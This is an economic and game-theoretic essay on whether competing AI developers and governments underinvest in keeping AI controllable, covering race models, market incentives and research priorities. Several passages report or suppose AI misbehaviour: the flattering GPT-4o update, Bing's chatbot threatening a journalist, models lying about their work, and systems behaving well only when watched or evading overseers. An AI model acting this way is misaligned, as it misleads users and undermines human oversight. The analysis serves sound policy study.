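# Do Competing Developers and States Invest Enough in Keeping AI Controllable?

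## Why a shared interest in control may not be enough

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. There are only a handful, most of them in the United States and China, and they compete for customers, engineers, chips and capital. Their governments also compete, because they expect leadership in AI to bring economic and military power. More and more AI systems are agents, programs that carry out long tasks, such as writing and running software, with little supervision.

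No developer or government wants a system that it cannot control. But control takes money, computing power and time, and whoever devotes more of these to control has less left for staying ahead. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether competitors who all want control invest enough in it, partly because they mean different things by "control" and by "enough".

### What control is and what it costs

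Controllability is the degree to which people can direct, monitor, correct and stop an AI system. Alignment, which means making a system pursue what its developers and users intend, is only one means to controllability. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, this requires four things: the ability to set and revise goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with obstacles; and compatible goals among the parts of the system. Only the last is alignment. People may still be able to control a badly aligned system for as long as somebody can switch it off, but if nobody can monitor a system, they have to rely on its good behaviour even when it is well aligned.

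Loss of control means that an AI system acts against human intent and people cannot stop or correct it. Official definitions differ on how final this is. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report's definition also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research instead propose three degrees, based on how badly an event hurts people and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" causes some harm and is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, up to human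 extinction.

The important economic distinction is between deviation and more serious failures. If a company's AI customer-service agent insults a buyer, the company loses the buyer and complains to the developer, but a disaster mostly harms people who were never customers.

Safety investment is the money, staff and computing power that a developer commits, or the delay it accepts, to make AI more controllable. It supports research into better methods, testing before release, monitoring of systems in use, and security against theft and tampering. It also allows time to finish this work before the next model arrives. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes that developers may also give up lucrative products or limit performance, as when a self-driving car is made safer by capping its speed. The largest sacrifice may be the first-mover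 advantage. The first company in a market can gather secrets or patents, win customers who find it expensive to switch, and claim scarce hardware and talent. Askell and her co-authors concede that this advantage may be weak or absent in AI, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and enter with a clearer view of the market.

### Enough for whom?

Suppose there are three developers, and a safety measure costs 2 and lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The disaster would cost each developer 50, whoever caused it, and society as a whole 1,000, including the developers' losses.

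| Whose losses count | Loss in a disaster | Value of the measure | Worth a cost of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer that pays | 50 | 0.5 | No |
| All three developers together | 150 | 1.5 | No |
| Society | 1,000 | 10 | Yes |

The developer would have to spend 2 to gain 0.5, so it declines, although society would gain 10. Economists call the benefit to others an externality, which is a cost or benefit that the chooser ignores because it falls on others. Each row of the table also gives a possible meaning of "adequate" safety investment, and people who argue about whether developers spend enough are often using different meanings.

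The middle row deserves more attention because many proposals aim at an agreement among developers, yet in this example three developers bound by a perfect agreement would still turn the measure down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) draws the same distinction in a formal model. In that model, a common rule makes developers account for the danger they create for one another, but not for harm to everyone else or benefits to consumers.

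A second problem is that much safety research is a public good, which others can use without paying for it or using it up. A developer that publishes a better way to monitor agents bears the whole cost of finding it, while its rivals get the method for free. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds a similar problem in the supply chain. When one company supplies a model to many businesses, its safety training helps all of them, but its fees recover only part of that value, so it may invest too little.

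In the same economic model, however, competing businesses that build on the AI model generally spend *more* on safety than would maximise their joint profit, because a firm with fewer costly accidents can take sales from its rivals. So competition does not always lower safety spending. But Tsoy's result covers toxic output, bad advice and similar errors, and expressly excludes catastrophes.

Suppose there is also a prize worth 100, the profit or power that goes to whoever arrives first, and the safety measure slows its developer enough to cut the chance of winning by five percentage points. The expected loss is 5, which raises the private cost of the measure to 7, while the private benefit is still 0.5. The developer would now adopt the measure only if its own loss from a disaster exceeded 700, compared with 200 without the prize. The prize does not change the measure's cost to the three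 developers together, because one of them wins the 100 in any case. Nor does it change the cost to society, provided it does not matter who wins. That condition matters in practice, because a developer that thinks itself more careful than its rivals can describe its own lead as a safety measure, and so can a government.

If all three developers adopt the measure at once, nobody falls behind and the extra loss of 5 disappears. Developers therefore lose much less by acting together than through unilateral restraint, which means slowing down or spending on safety without a matching promise from rivals.

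### Two games with different remedies

Countries may not choose restraint even when it requires less sacrifice. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects precautions. The country that arrives first receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe. Racing against a restrained rival raises a country's expected winnings by (0.5 − x)(A − B), so it benefits the country only if this gain is larger than c.

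If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the gain is 20. For a shared cost of 10, the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma (c = 10) | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **Race** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

Each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 70 rather than 60 if the rival holds back, and 50 rather than 30 if the rival races. Both therefore race and end with 50 each, though both would have preferred the 60 they would get if both held back. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. The game changes if the shared cost rises to 30.

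| Assurance game (c = 30) | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **Race** | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

Here each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do. If it expects restraint, it can expect a payoff of 60 from restraint and 50 from racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and fear that the other side will race can be enough to make both sides race, which is the worse outcome.

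In the prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't help, because a side that is certain its rival will hold back still gains 10 by racing. An agreement therefore needs penalties. With these numbers, a penalty of more than 10 on whoever races makes mutual restraint stable, and one of more than 20 makes restraint the better choice even against a rival that races. The assurance game needs no penalty, because each side will hold back once it puts the chance of the other's restraint above two in three. The two sides need only make their conduct visible and their promises believable, though that can still be hard. Even where the United States and China both fear the risks more than they want the lead, Abraham and her co-authors advise them to build ways of sharing information and checking each other's commitments.

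Two features of the tables limit the conclusions we can draw from them. First, in the RAND model c is the same whether one side accelerates or both do, so a second racer adds no danger and racing is always the best reply to racing. If the second racer raised c by more than 20, holding back would be the better reply. Second, the players act on the risk they perceive. If one government believes the first table and the other believes the second, the government that believes the first will race, and the other, knowing this, will race too.

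The players' incentives can also change during the game. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm keeps going regardless of what its rival does as long as the danger is small relative to the profit from further progress. Once the danger is large enough, the firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

### What two chief executives said at Davos

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, the heads of two frontier developers suggested that slower AI progress would be better but would depend on what others did. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that a slightly slower pace might be good, so that "we can get this right societally", but that it would require some coordination. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline of five to ten years until artificial general intelligence,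 AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, to his own forecast of one or two. The moderator pointed out that he could just slow down. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them was very hard to get. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two could work that out. In a separate panel, when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, Hassabis said, "I think so."

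Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, a newsletter article from the same week, described the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh open their paper with the same statements and ask why coordination is hard. The executives' statements fit either game, because mutual restraint beats mutual racing in both tables. Telling the games apart requires knowing whether Hassabis or Amodei would keep holding back if a rival did so and nobody could punish a breach. Amodei's answer suggests that he sees one game with foreign rivals, where he asks for enforcement, and another with domestic ones, where trust might be enough. But his answer is weak evidence, because he can express a conditional wish without giving anything up, and the export ban he recommended would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

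Askell and her co-authors note that the further ahead a front-runner is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. Gan lists the six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls, in September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The first five train frontier models, and their order shifts. The Davos moderator recalled that Google had seemed to lag behind OpenAI a year earlier and no longer did. The best downloadable Chinese models trail the leaders by some months. A lead of a few months might allow a delay of some weeks, but it would not allow the years that Hassabis and Amodei said they would like to have.

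### The optimistic and the pessimistic thesis

Optimists argue that developers have a commercial reason to keep AI controllable, because an agent that ignores its instructions is worth little to the business that bought it. Developers therefore compete on control as they do on price, and control becomes more valuable to customers as they hand more work to AI. A disaster would also hurt the developer that caused it and bring regulation on the whole industry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes a comment that developers "will want to avoid an AI Three Mile Island", referring to the 1979 American reactor accident, and that the industry has easy ways to slow the race. Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026) reported Hassabis's suggestion that market pressure for safety could be a "training run" for the far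 greater risks of more autonomous systems. If he is right, developers will already have the habits and tools to control AI when they need them most.

Pessimists argue that developers have too little incentive to be careful. A careful developer bears the full burden of its caution, may lose the prize, and keeps only a small fraction of the benefit. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, as Askell and her co-authors point out, so they cannot pay more for a safer one. Being careful also does not protect a developer from a rival's disaster. In another comment from the expert survey, a respondent predicts that firms will release models even when they privately think outsized harm is probable.

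Both sides can agree that developers will pay for a good deal of control, but they disagree about whether developers will pay enough for the kind that customers don't see. The methods that stop an agent from deleting the wrong files may also stop a far more capable system from evading its overseers. If so, the market would finance protection against disaster as a by-product, and the externality would matter little. But if that protection takes separate research, and months in which a rival can pull ahead, the developer's own incentive to fund it shrinks to the 0.5 in the example.

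## The argument that customers, staff and investors will pay for control

The optimistic argument relies on buyers being able to leave. If an AI agent that handles a business's accounts pays the wrong people, the business cancels its subscription, and the developer loses revenue until it fixes the fault. Developers therefore have a financial reason to invest in control, and competition strengthens that reason because buyers can move to whichever developer controls its AI best.

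Askell and colleagues write that, for products in general, market pressure favors safety only if both the company and its customers know how dangerous the product is. When they do, customers refuse a dangerous product or pay less for it, and the company also risks lawsuits, new regulation and a damaged reputation. They add that owners and employees usually dislike harming people, so an analysis that assumes owners and employees care only about profit describes something like the worst case.

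### Safety as a selling point

*If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* (Belfield, 2023) cites GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as evidence that safety work pays. OpenAI had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before the release. In the company's own tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for forbidden content, and 40% more likely to give factual answers. Belfield contrasts this with products that companies had to withdraw. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after release because it was making racist statements. Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model that invented academic papers, after three days in 2022. ChatGPT stayed online, passed 100 million users and began to earn money from subscriptions.

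These cases show that public embarrassment is expensive. They are weaker evidence that safety attracts customers, since GPT-4 also reasoned and wrote code much better than earlier models. A company can also sometimes end the embarrassment without finding out why its model misbehaved. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist and then threatened them, Microsoft limited the length of conversations and stopped the chatbot from answering questions about itself. Belfield noted that it was still unclear why the model had behaved so strangely.

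A bolder version of the argument relies on public opposition to dangerous systems. If many experts believed that a new system had a 10% chance of destroying humanity, the press, the developer's own board and employees, and national security officials would all try to stop its release. Alignment could then become the main obstacle to selling advanced AI, and a developer with a convincing solution would beat its competitors. Even a 50% chance of this happening would make alignment research commercially valuable.

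This version of the argument works only if the public notices the danger in time and can tell a real solution from one that is only reassuring. It also applies only to releasing a system, since a developer can use a dangerous system for its own research without selling it.

### How a safety method became a product feature

Optimists can point to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that customers plainly did pay for. A newly trained language model only predicts how a text continues, so it may answer a question with more questions. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) note in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy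 and Strategy, that researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique. It also made models far more helpful, because they learned to work out what a user was asking for. Developers use the same training to teach a chatbot to carry out reasonable requests and refuse criminal ones.

The forum essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* also supports such work, arguing that researchers can make little progress on difficult alignment problems until they have put basic solutions into practice, and that they learn more from studying a working system than from predicting its failures. On this view, commercial demand funds the groundwork, even if it doesn't fund all the work that must follow.

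But RLHF rewards answers that people approve of, and approval is a good guide to quality only when people can judge the answer. Nobody can reliably check 100,000 lines of unfamiliar code by reading them, so a model may win approval for code that merely looks right. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to put more effort into extending RLHF than into speculative methods such as debate, because RLHF brings benefits sooner.

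### Failures that buyers do not see

If a business gives an agent 1,000 tasks a month and the agent fails at one in a hundred, the business sees ten failures a month and will soon complain or leave. If the agent does something disastrous once in a million tasks, the business can expect to wait about 83 years to see it. Ten thousand such businesses would suffer ten disasters a month between them, but almost none would have learned about the risk from its own experience. The developer might notice the pattern in its records, but the risk hardly affects the price that any one customer will pay.

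Concealed failures are even harder to price. A system that behaves well only when it might be caught has the same record as one that always behaves well. Customers who rely on that record will pay the same for both, so a developer that spends more to build the second kind earns no more from them.

Optimists can answer that buyers rarely judge complicated products for themselves. Most passengers don't understand aircraft engines, but they trust the people who inspect them. If researchers caught advanced systems carrying out harmful plans in the laboratory, customers might well demand an independent assessment before buying. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on assessors who can do the job. Askell and her co-authors warn that developers themselves may be unable to measure the dangers of their systems, and that an overconfident developer will spend too little on safety even if it means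 well. Customers also have other priorities. In 2025 many people switched to models from several developers that sometimes lied to users about their work, because those models were more capable.

Even with better information, the market would still leave out the interests of people who buy nothing. Askell and her co-authors give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver who chose it. They also describe Microsoft's request for regulation of facial recognition. A company that builds safeguards against misuse pays for them, but much of the benefit goes to the people its customers would otherwise watch, so Microsoft wanted a rule that would bind its competitors too. In the largest disasters, the damage would also exceed the company's losses, because a company can lose no more than it owns.

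How much developers can learn from customers also depends on how fast AI improves. If it improves gradually, customers use each generation before the next one arrives, and developers can correct a mildly disobedient system while the damage is small. Askell and her co-authors expect market forces to do little if a single advance puts one company years ahead. That company could use its system to undermine competitors or seize resources, and would not need to sell it.

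### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them, endorsed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained that it had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training that had kept flattery in check. The standard tests before release looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for flattery and went ahead with the release.

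Optimists can cite this as the market working. Users complained, and OpenAI reversed the mistake within days, faster than any regulator would have, and promised to test for flattery in future. Pessimists can reply that customer satisfaction caused the mistake, since the ratings rewarded flattery and the trial users preferred the worse model. OpenAI acted because the fault was so blatant that people were sharing examples in public. A subtler fault might have passed every commercial test and stayed in use. The episode supports the pessimists about failures that are hard to see, because the information OpenAI collected from its customers was misleading.

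Developers had also published little on the subject. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of generative AI papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from January 2020 to March 2025. They weighted each paper by the share of its authors who worked at these companies. Of roughly 1,500 papers by this measure, only six dealt with flattery, persuasion, addiction or reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted.

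A product can also hold its users' attention while harming them. Strauss and colleagues describe lawsuits alleging that Character.AI designed its companion chatbots to be addictive and that the chatbots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Courts may make such a company pay for the harm, but the company can't detect it early from its customers' enthusiasm.

### A model of businesses that buy AI

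Tsoy examines the commercial argument with a formal model. A provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The language model makes each agency cheaper to run, but its errors, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, lose the agency money and damage its reputation. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm then decides how much training to add with its own data. Finally, the firms choose how much to sell, which determines prices. In the basic version, errors cost the provider nothing directly, so it invests in safety only because a safer language model earns higher fees.

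Safety training brings diminishing returns. A firm's cost per unit sold is

a + b / N^β,

where N is the amount of useful safety data, b is the size of the avoidable accident cost, and β sets how quickly training reduces it. N combines the firm's own data, k, with the provider's data, n. The provider's data are less relevant to the firm's particular business, so they count only as n^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1, and N = k + n^ρ. Each firm adds data until another data point would cost as much as it saves. It therefore aims for

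N* = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the price of a data point and A is the profit that the firm gains for each unit by which its costs fall.

The sales that a safer firm takes from its rivals are a gain for the firm but not for the industry. If there are m firms, and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the firm values a cost reduction more highly than the industry does by a factor of

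(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ).

With four firms and γ = 0.5, the factor is 2, so half of a firm's gain comes out of its rivals' profits. If β = 1, each firm aims for about 41% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit.

The industry's profit is a low standard, however. With the same numbers, the firms fall about 6% short of the level that is best for them and their customers together, and even that standard leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers. Adding competitors also doesn't necessarily make products safer, because each firm then earns less profit and its target N* falls. Firms in a crowded market aim for less safety than firms with fewer rivals, even though they spend more on it than is in their joint interest.

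The provider's shortfall depends on how much of the benefit it can win in bargaining. Suppose ρ = 0.5 and the provider keeps half the benefit and charges a flat subscription. It then buys about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry, as long as the firms also do some training. Charging by use leaves it with a smaller share of the benefit, which weakens its incentive further. The firms would gain as a group by paying the provider to do more, but each bargains separately.

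This does not always make the finished product less safe. As long as the firms do some training themselves, they make up whatever the provider leaves out and still reach N*. The only harm is wasted money, because several firms repeat work that the provider could have done once. But this holds only for faults the firms can repair. A travel agency can train an assistant to answer questions about bookings, but it cannot find out whether a frontier model conceals its intentions, so nobody makes up what the provider leaves out for that kind of failure.

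Tsoy also works out how different policies would change the result.

| Policy | Effect on safety | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for the firms' finished products | Rises if the standard is above what firms already choose | Firms may stop using the language model |
| Minimum standard for the provider's model | Rises only if the provider's training alone exceeds the firms' target; below that, firms cut their own training to match | The provider may leave the market |
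| Larger fines for accidents | Rises | Profits fall, which may slow adoption |
| Subsidies for safety training | Rises if the money goes to the firms while they train, and otherwise to the provider | Costs public money |

A moderate standard for the provider can be worthwhile even where it leaves final safety unchanged, because it moves training to the provider, whose work serves everybody. In an earlier model with one provider and one firm, weak regulation could make AI less safe. Tsoy finds no such effect, but he assumes that auditors can measure safety and enforce the standard perfectly. That assumption is plausible for the everyday errors in his model, but much less so for the catastrophes he leaves out.

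### The race to the top

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that safe practices also help developers recruit staff and protect their reputations. In what he calls a "race to the top", one developer adopts a safe practice and benefits from it, and its rivals copy it so as not to look irresponsible. In a podcast interview with Lex Fridman in November 2024, he gave the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic worked on it for years without commercial benefit, but the work attracted researchers. Amodei said that he encouraged new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic, and that interpretability teams then appeared elsewhere. He accepted that Anthropic lost some of its advantage as a result, since the purpose was to change what rivals did.

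Delaney and colleagues agree that good interpretability research helps with hiring, because technical experts can recognise it even if customers can't. Developers may also copy each other's safety policies. Anthropic issued a policy in September 2023 on how it would test for dangers and respond to them as its models improved. OpenAI followed later that year and Google DeepMind in 2024. This order does not prove that they copied Anthropic, since governments were asking for such policies at the time. Interpretability is also an imperfect example of copying, because Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's work on it, had previously led similar work at OpenAI.

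A harder problem is that rivals have most reason to copy measures that are visible and require little sacrifice. The safety measure in the earlier example set its developer back by 7, mostly by lowering its chance of winning the prize, and brought it a benefit of 0.5. To make up the difference, the measure would have to attract customers and recruits worth another 6.5. Even if every rival had copied it, any one of them could still gain 6.5 by dropping it alone, so the reward for keeping it would have to last. Such a reward may be enough to justify an interpretability team or a published policy, but probably not a delay of several months, especially if outsiders could not tell what the developer had done with the time.

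Leading by example gives rivals another reason to hurry, because a developer must keep its models near the frontier for rivals and recruits to take it seriously. The race to the top therefore helps on balance only if the benefits of the safety practices that spread outweigh the time lost. A list of copied practices is not enough to establish this.

Some investors are betting that safety will be profitable. *How profits can drive AI safety* describes Ralston's venture fund, which backs companies that sell protective tools. One protects small businesses against cyberattacks, and another verifies where an AI computation takes place. Ralston compares these companies with the cybersecurity industry, which he values at $300 billion, and argues that billions of people board aircraft only because flying has become so safe. *why ai safety should be for profit*, a forum post from 2026, argues that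 being the trustworthy supplier can be a commercial strategy for AI developers too.

These investments give specialists a reason to build tools that developers might neglect. But the tools Ralston describes protect the customers who pay for them, and he writes that threats such as misaligned systems are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions". Passengers' preferences alone did not make flying safe either. Askell and her co-authors suggest that older industries avoid a race to the bottom because regulation, self-regulation and liability add to the pressure from customers.

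### What companies choose to study

If customers directed safety research, companies would concentrate on work that improves their products. To test a similar claim, Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted each into one category. They asked how far each kind of research would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful.

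| Research area | Papers | Commercial incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | Makes models more helpful and prevents embarrassing answers |
| Interpretability | 19 | Attracts researchers and may help in designing better models |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Opens markets where errors are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Prepares for regulation and supports claims of safety |
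| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | Weak, because restrictions may make agents less useful |
| Models deliberately built to misbehave, for study | 1 | Weak, and may bring bad publicity, regulation or legal liability |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0 | Useful to customers, but nobody can easily tell whose system is to blame |
| Controlling a system that may be misaligned | 0 | Little, beyond allowing riskier systems into use |

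The other seven papers covered honesty, removing dangerous knowledge from models, and designs that are safe from the outset. The four largest categories account for 86% of the papers, and companies have a fairly clear reason to pursue most of that work. One of the two categories with no papers is the closest to controllability, since it covers ways to keep a system in check even if its alignment has failed.

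Published papers measure effort imperfectly. Companies may keep research on robustness secret so that attackers cannot use it, and the search missed work that Google DeepMind had done on interacting systems. Companies' research has also changed since July 2024. Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would take up control research if outsiders showed its promise, and companies have since published on it. The researchers saw little commercial reason for more work on models deliberately made to misbehave, but thought that Anthropic might continue it anyway. Anthropic has since published several such studies, so its staff's convictions evidently influence its research as well as its sales.

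Commercial pressure can harm even well-funded areas. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company has an incentive to design safety evaluations that its own models will pass. Hiring an outside firm to design them only partly solves this, because companies may prefer firms with easier tests. Counting papers on evaluation would not reveal this problem.

Strauss and colleagues find a different gap, in companies' research on high-stakes uses and risks. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers, compared with 12% at six leading American universities, but the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing before release. Only 4% of their papers covered topics such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Strauss and colleagues blame both a preoccupation with existential risk and commercial incentives, since a company has little to gain from publicising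 harm done by its own products. The preoccupation with existential risk fits poorly with the idea that customers set the agenda.

Safety research is concentrated in a few areas across the whole field, not only at companies. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classifies 2,182 safety papers published between 2020 and 2025 and finds that 72% of them cover interpretability, attacking models to find their weaknesses, or alignment training. Academics have no AI model to sell, so habit, convenience and the standards of scientific conferences must explain part of the pattern. Commercial incentives explain more about why companies studied and sold human feedback while the three leading developers had published nothing by mid-2024 on methods for containing a disobedient system.

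## Models in which developers choose once between speed and safety

Customers, recruits and investors reward some kinds of control, but other precautions slow a developer down and earn it nothing. Economists and AI researchers have built formal models of these unrewarded precautions. In the simplest, each developer chooses once how much speed to give up for safety. It can predict its rivals' choices but can't observe them and adjust. These models leave out how trust might grow or break down, but they are useful for finding which features of a race reduce safety, and by how much.

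### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0, no precautions, and 1, total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. This risk depends only on the winner's precautions, because no other team finishes.

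A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team does not care whose AI succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the strongest team is ahead of the second by D. The leader wants to be as safe as it can, because winning is worth s to it. But the second team can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − D, which would give it a payoff of about s − D. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It therefore stays behind only as long as

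s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, or s ≤ D/e.

The leader can afford safety of D/e and no more, up to the maximum of 1. Armstrong and his co-authors give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2, the leader can set its level of precautions, s, 0.2 higher than its rival's and still draw level. If e = 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.5 instead, it would be overtaken by the second team, which would get a payoff of 0.3 by overtaking and only 0.25 by letting the leader win. If e = 1, the leader chooses only s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. To choose total safety, the leader would need a lead of 0.5 if e = 0.5 and a lead of 1 if e = 1.

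Halving the enmity therefore does as much good as doubling the lead. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. The formula also partly supports developers who describe their own lead as a safety measure. But only the lead over the nearest rival counts, and the leader has to use it to take more precautions. In the model it always does, because winning by a wide margin has no extra benefit. A real company may prefer to keep its lead, or may not know how large it is.

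### What teams know about each other

Armstrong and his co-authors also consider teams that know less. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and a high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. In one version, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. The researchers think this is close to the real state of AI research, because organisations know their resources but not how hard the problem is.

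All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it gains seε/μ. It also loses ε/n, because the danger rises by ε and it would have won anyway with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss are equal at s = μ/(en). In another version, each team knows only its own capability c and chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), so the weakest teams take the greatest risks.

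With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| All capabilities | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

In every column of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows its lead is narrow has to cut its precautions. Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on the parameters. Public knowledge is safer in the table when e = 0.5, but with two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is 42% if capabilities are public and 33% if they are private.

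Adding teams also raises the risk in every row. The exception is a race in which teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

The finding about information need not conflict with the RAND researchers' advice that the United States and China share more of it. They want each side to see whether the other is keeping its promises, whereas the dangerous knowledge in this model is about who is ahead. An inspector could in principle confirm that a developer has done its safety tests without revealing how good its models are. But developers already advertise their models' test scores, so the race is fairly close to the public version, at least for released models.

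Racing also makes the teams themselves worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, gives a formula for a firm's expected payoff before it knows its capability. With two firms, e = 1, μ = 1 and public capabilities, each firm can expect 1/6, compared with 1/2 if both took every precaution. A windfall clause, which is a promise to share out extremely large profits, would narrow the gap between winning and losing much as lower enmity does.

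### Why a small prize is enough

It is natural to hope that developers will be careful if they fear a disaster far more than they want to win. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that this may not be enough. In his model N players each choose how loosely to restrict a risky technology. For AI, looseness x stands for how much the system may do on its own. There is a threshold beyond which the technology destroys everyone, but nobody knows where it is, so the danger depends on the loosest choice that any player makes. If there is no disaster, player i wins a contest with probability

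xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + … + x_N^α),

where α measures how decisive a small advantage is.

A player that is stricter than the loosest one can relax its restrictions to match it, which improves its chances of winning without adding to the danger. All players therefore end up equally loose, even if some want to win much less than others. The player that values winning most alone determines how loose they are, because it is the first to gain from loosening its restrictions further.

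Suppose winning is worth 0.1 to every player, while a disaster costs 1. A player with these values would accept one more percentage point of disaster only for about ten more points of victory. If the danger rises in proportion to looseness, Polborn's formula for the chance of disaster in the least dangerous equilibrium is

P = 1 / [1 + (N² / (N − 1)) × (1 + π/N) / (απ)],

where π is the value of winning. With two players and α = 3, P is about 7%. With α = 30 it is 42%, though the players want to win no more than before.

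This is because small advantages become so valuable. With α = 30, a player that is 1% looser than its only rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 57%. If the danger is currently 10%, this adds only 0.1 percentage points to it, which is worthwhile even for a player that cares ten times more about survival than about winning. The rival makes the same calculation. Once both have loosened their restrictions, their chances are even again and the danger is higher. They stop loosening when the danger reaches 42%, because another 1% of looseness would then add about 0.4 points.

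Total recklessness is also an equilibrium for any parameter values, because no player gains by being the only careful one. Polborn thinks players would probably reach the better equilibrium, and shows that they would if they moved one after another.

How far this applies to AI depends on α. If customers can easily switch to a model that arrives a little later or does a little less on its own, a small advantage is not decisive and the danger stays low. For similar reasons, Askell and her co-authors doubted that being first in AI is worth much. Polborn also assumes that loosening restrictions has no drawback except the added danger. If the other drawbacks were large enough, even a very decisive contest would not lead to total recklessness.

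### Racing for something with negative value

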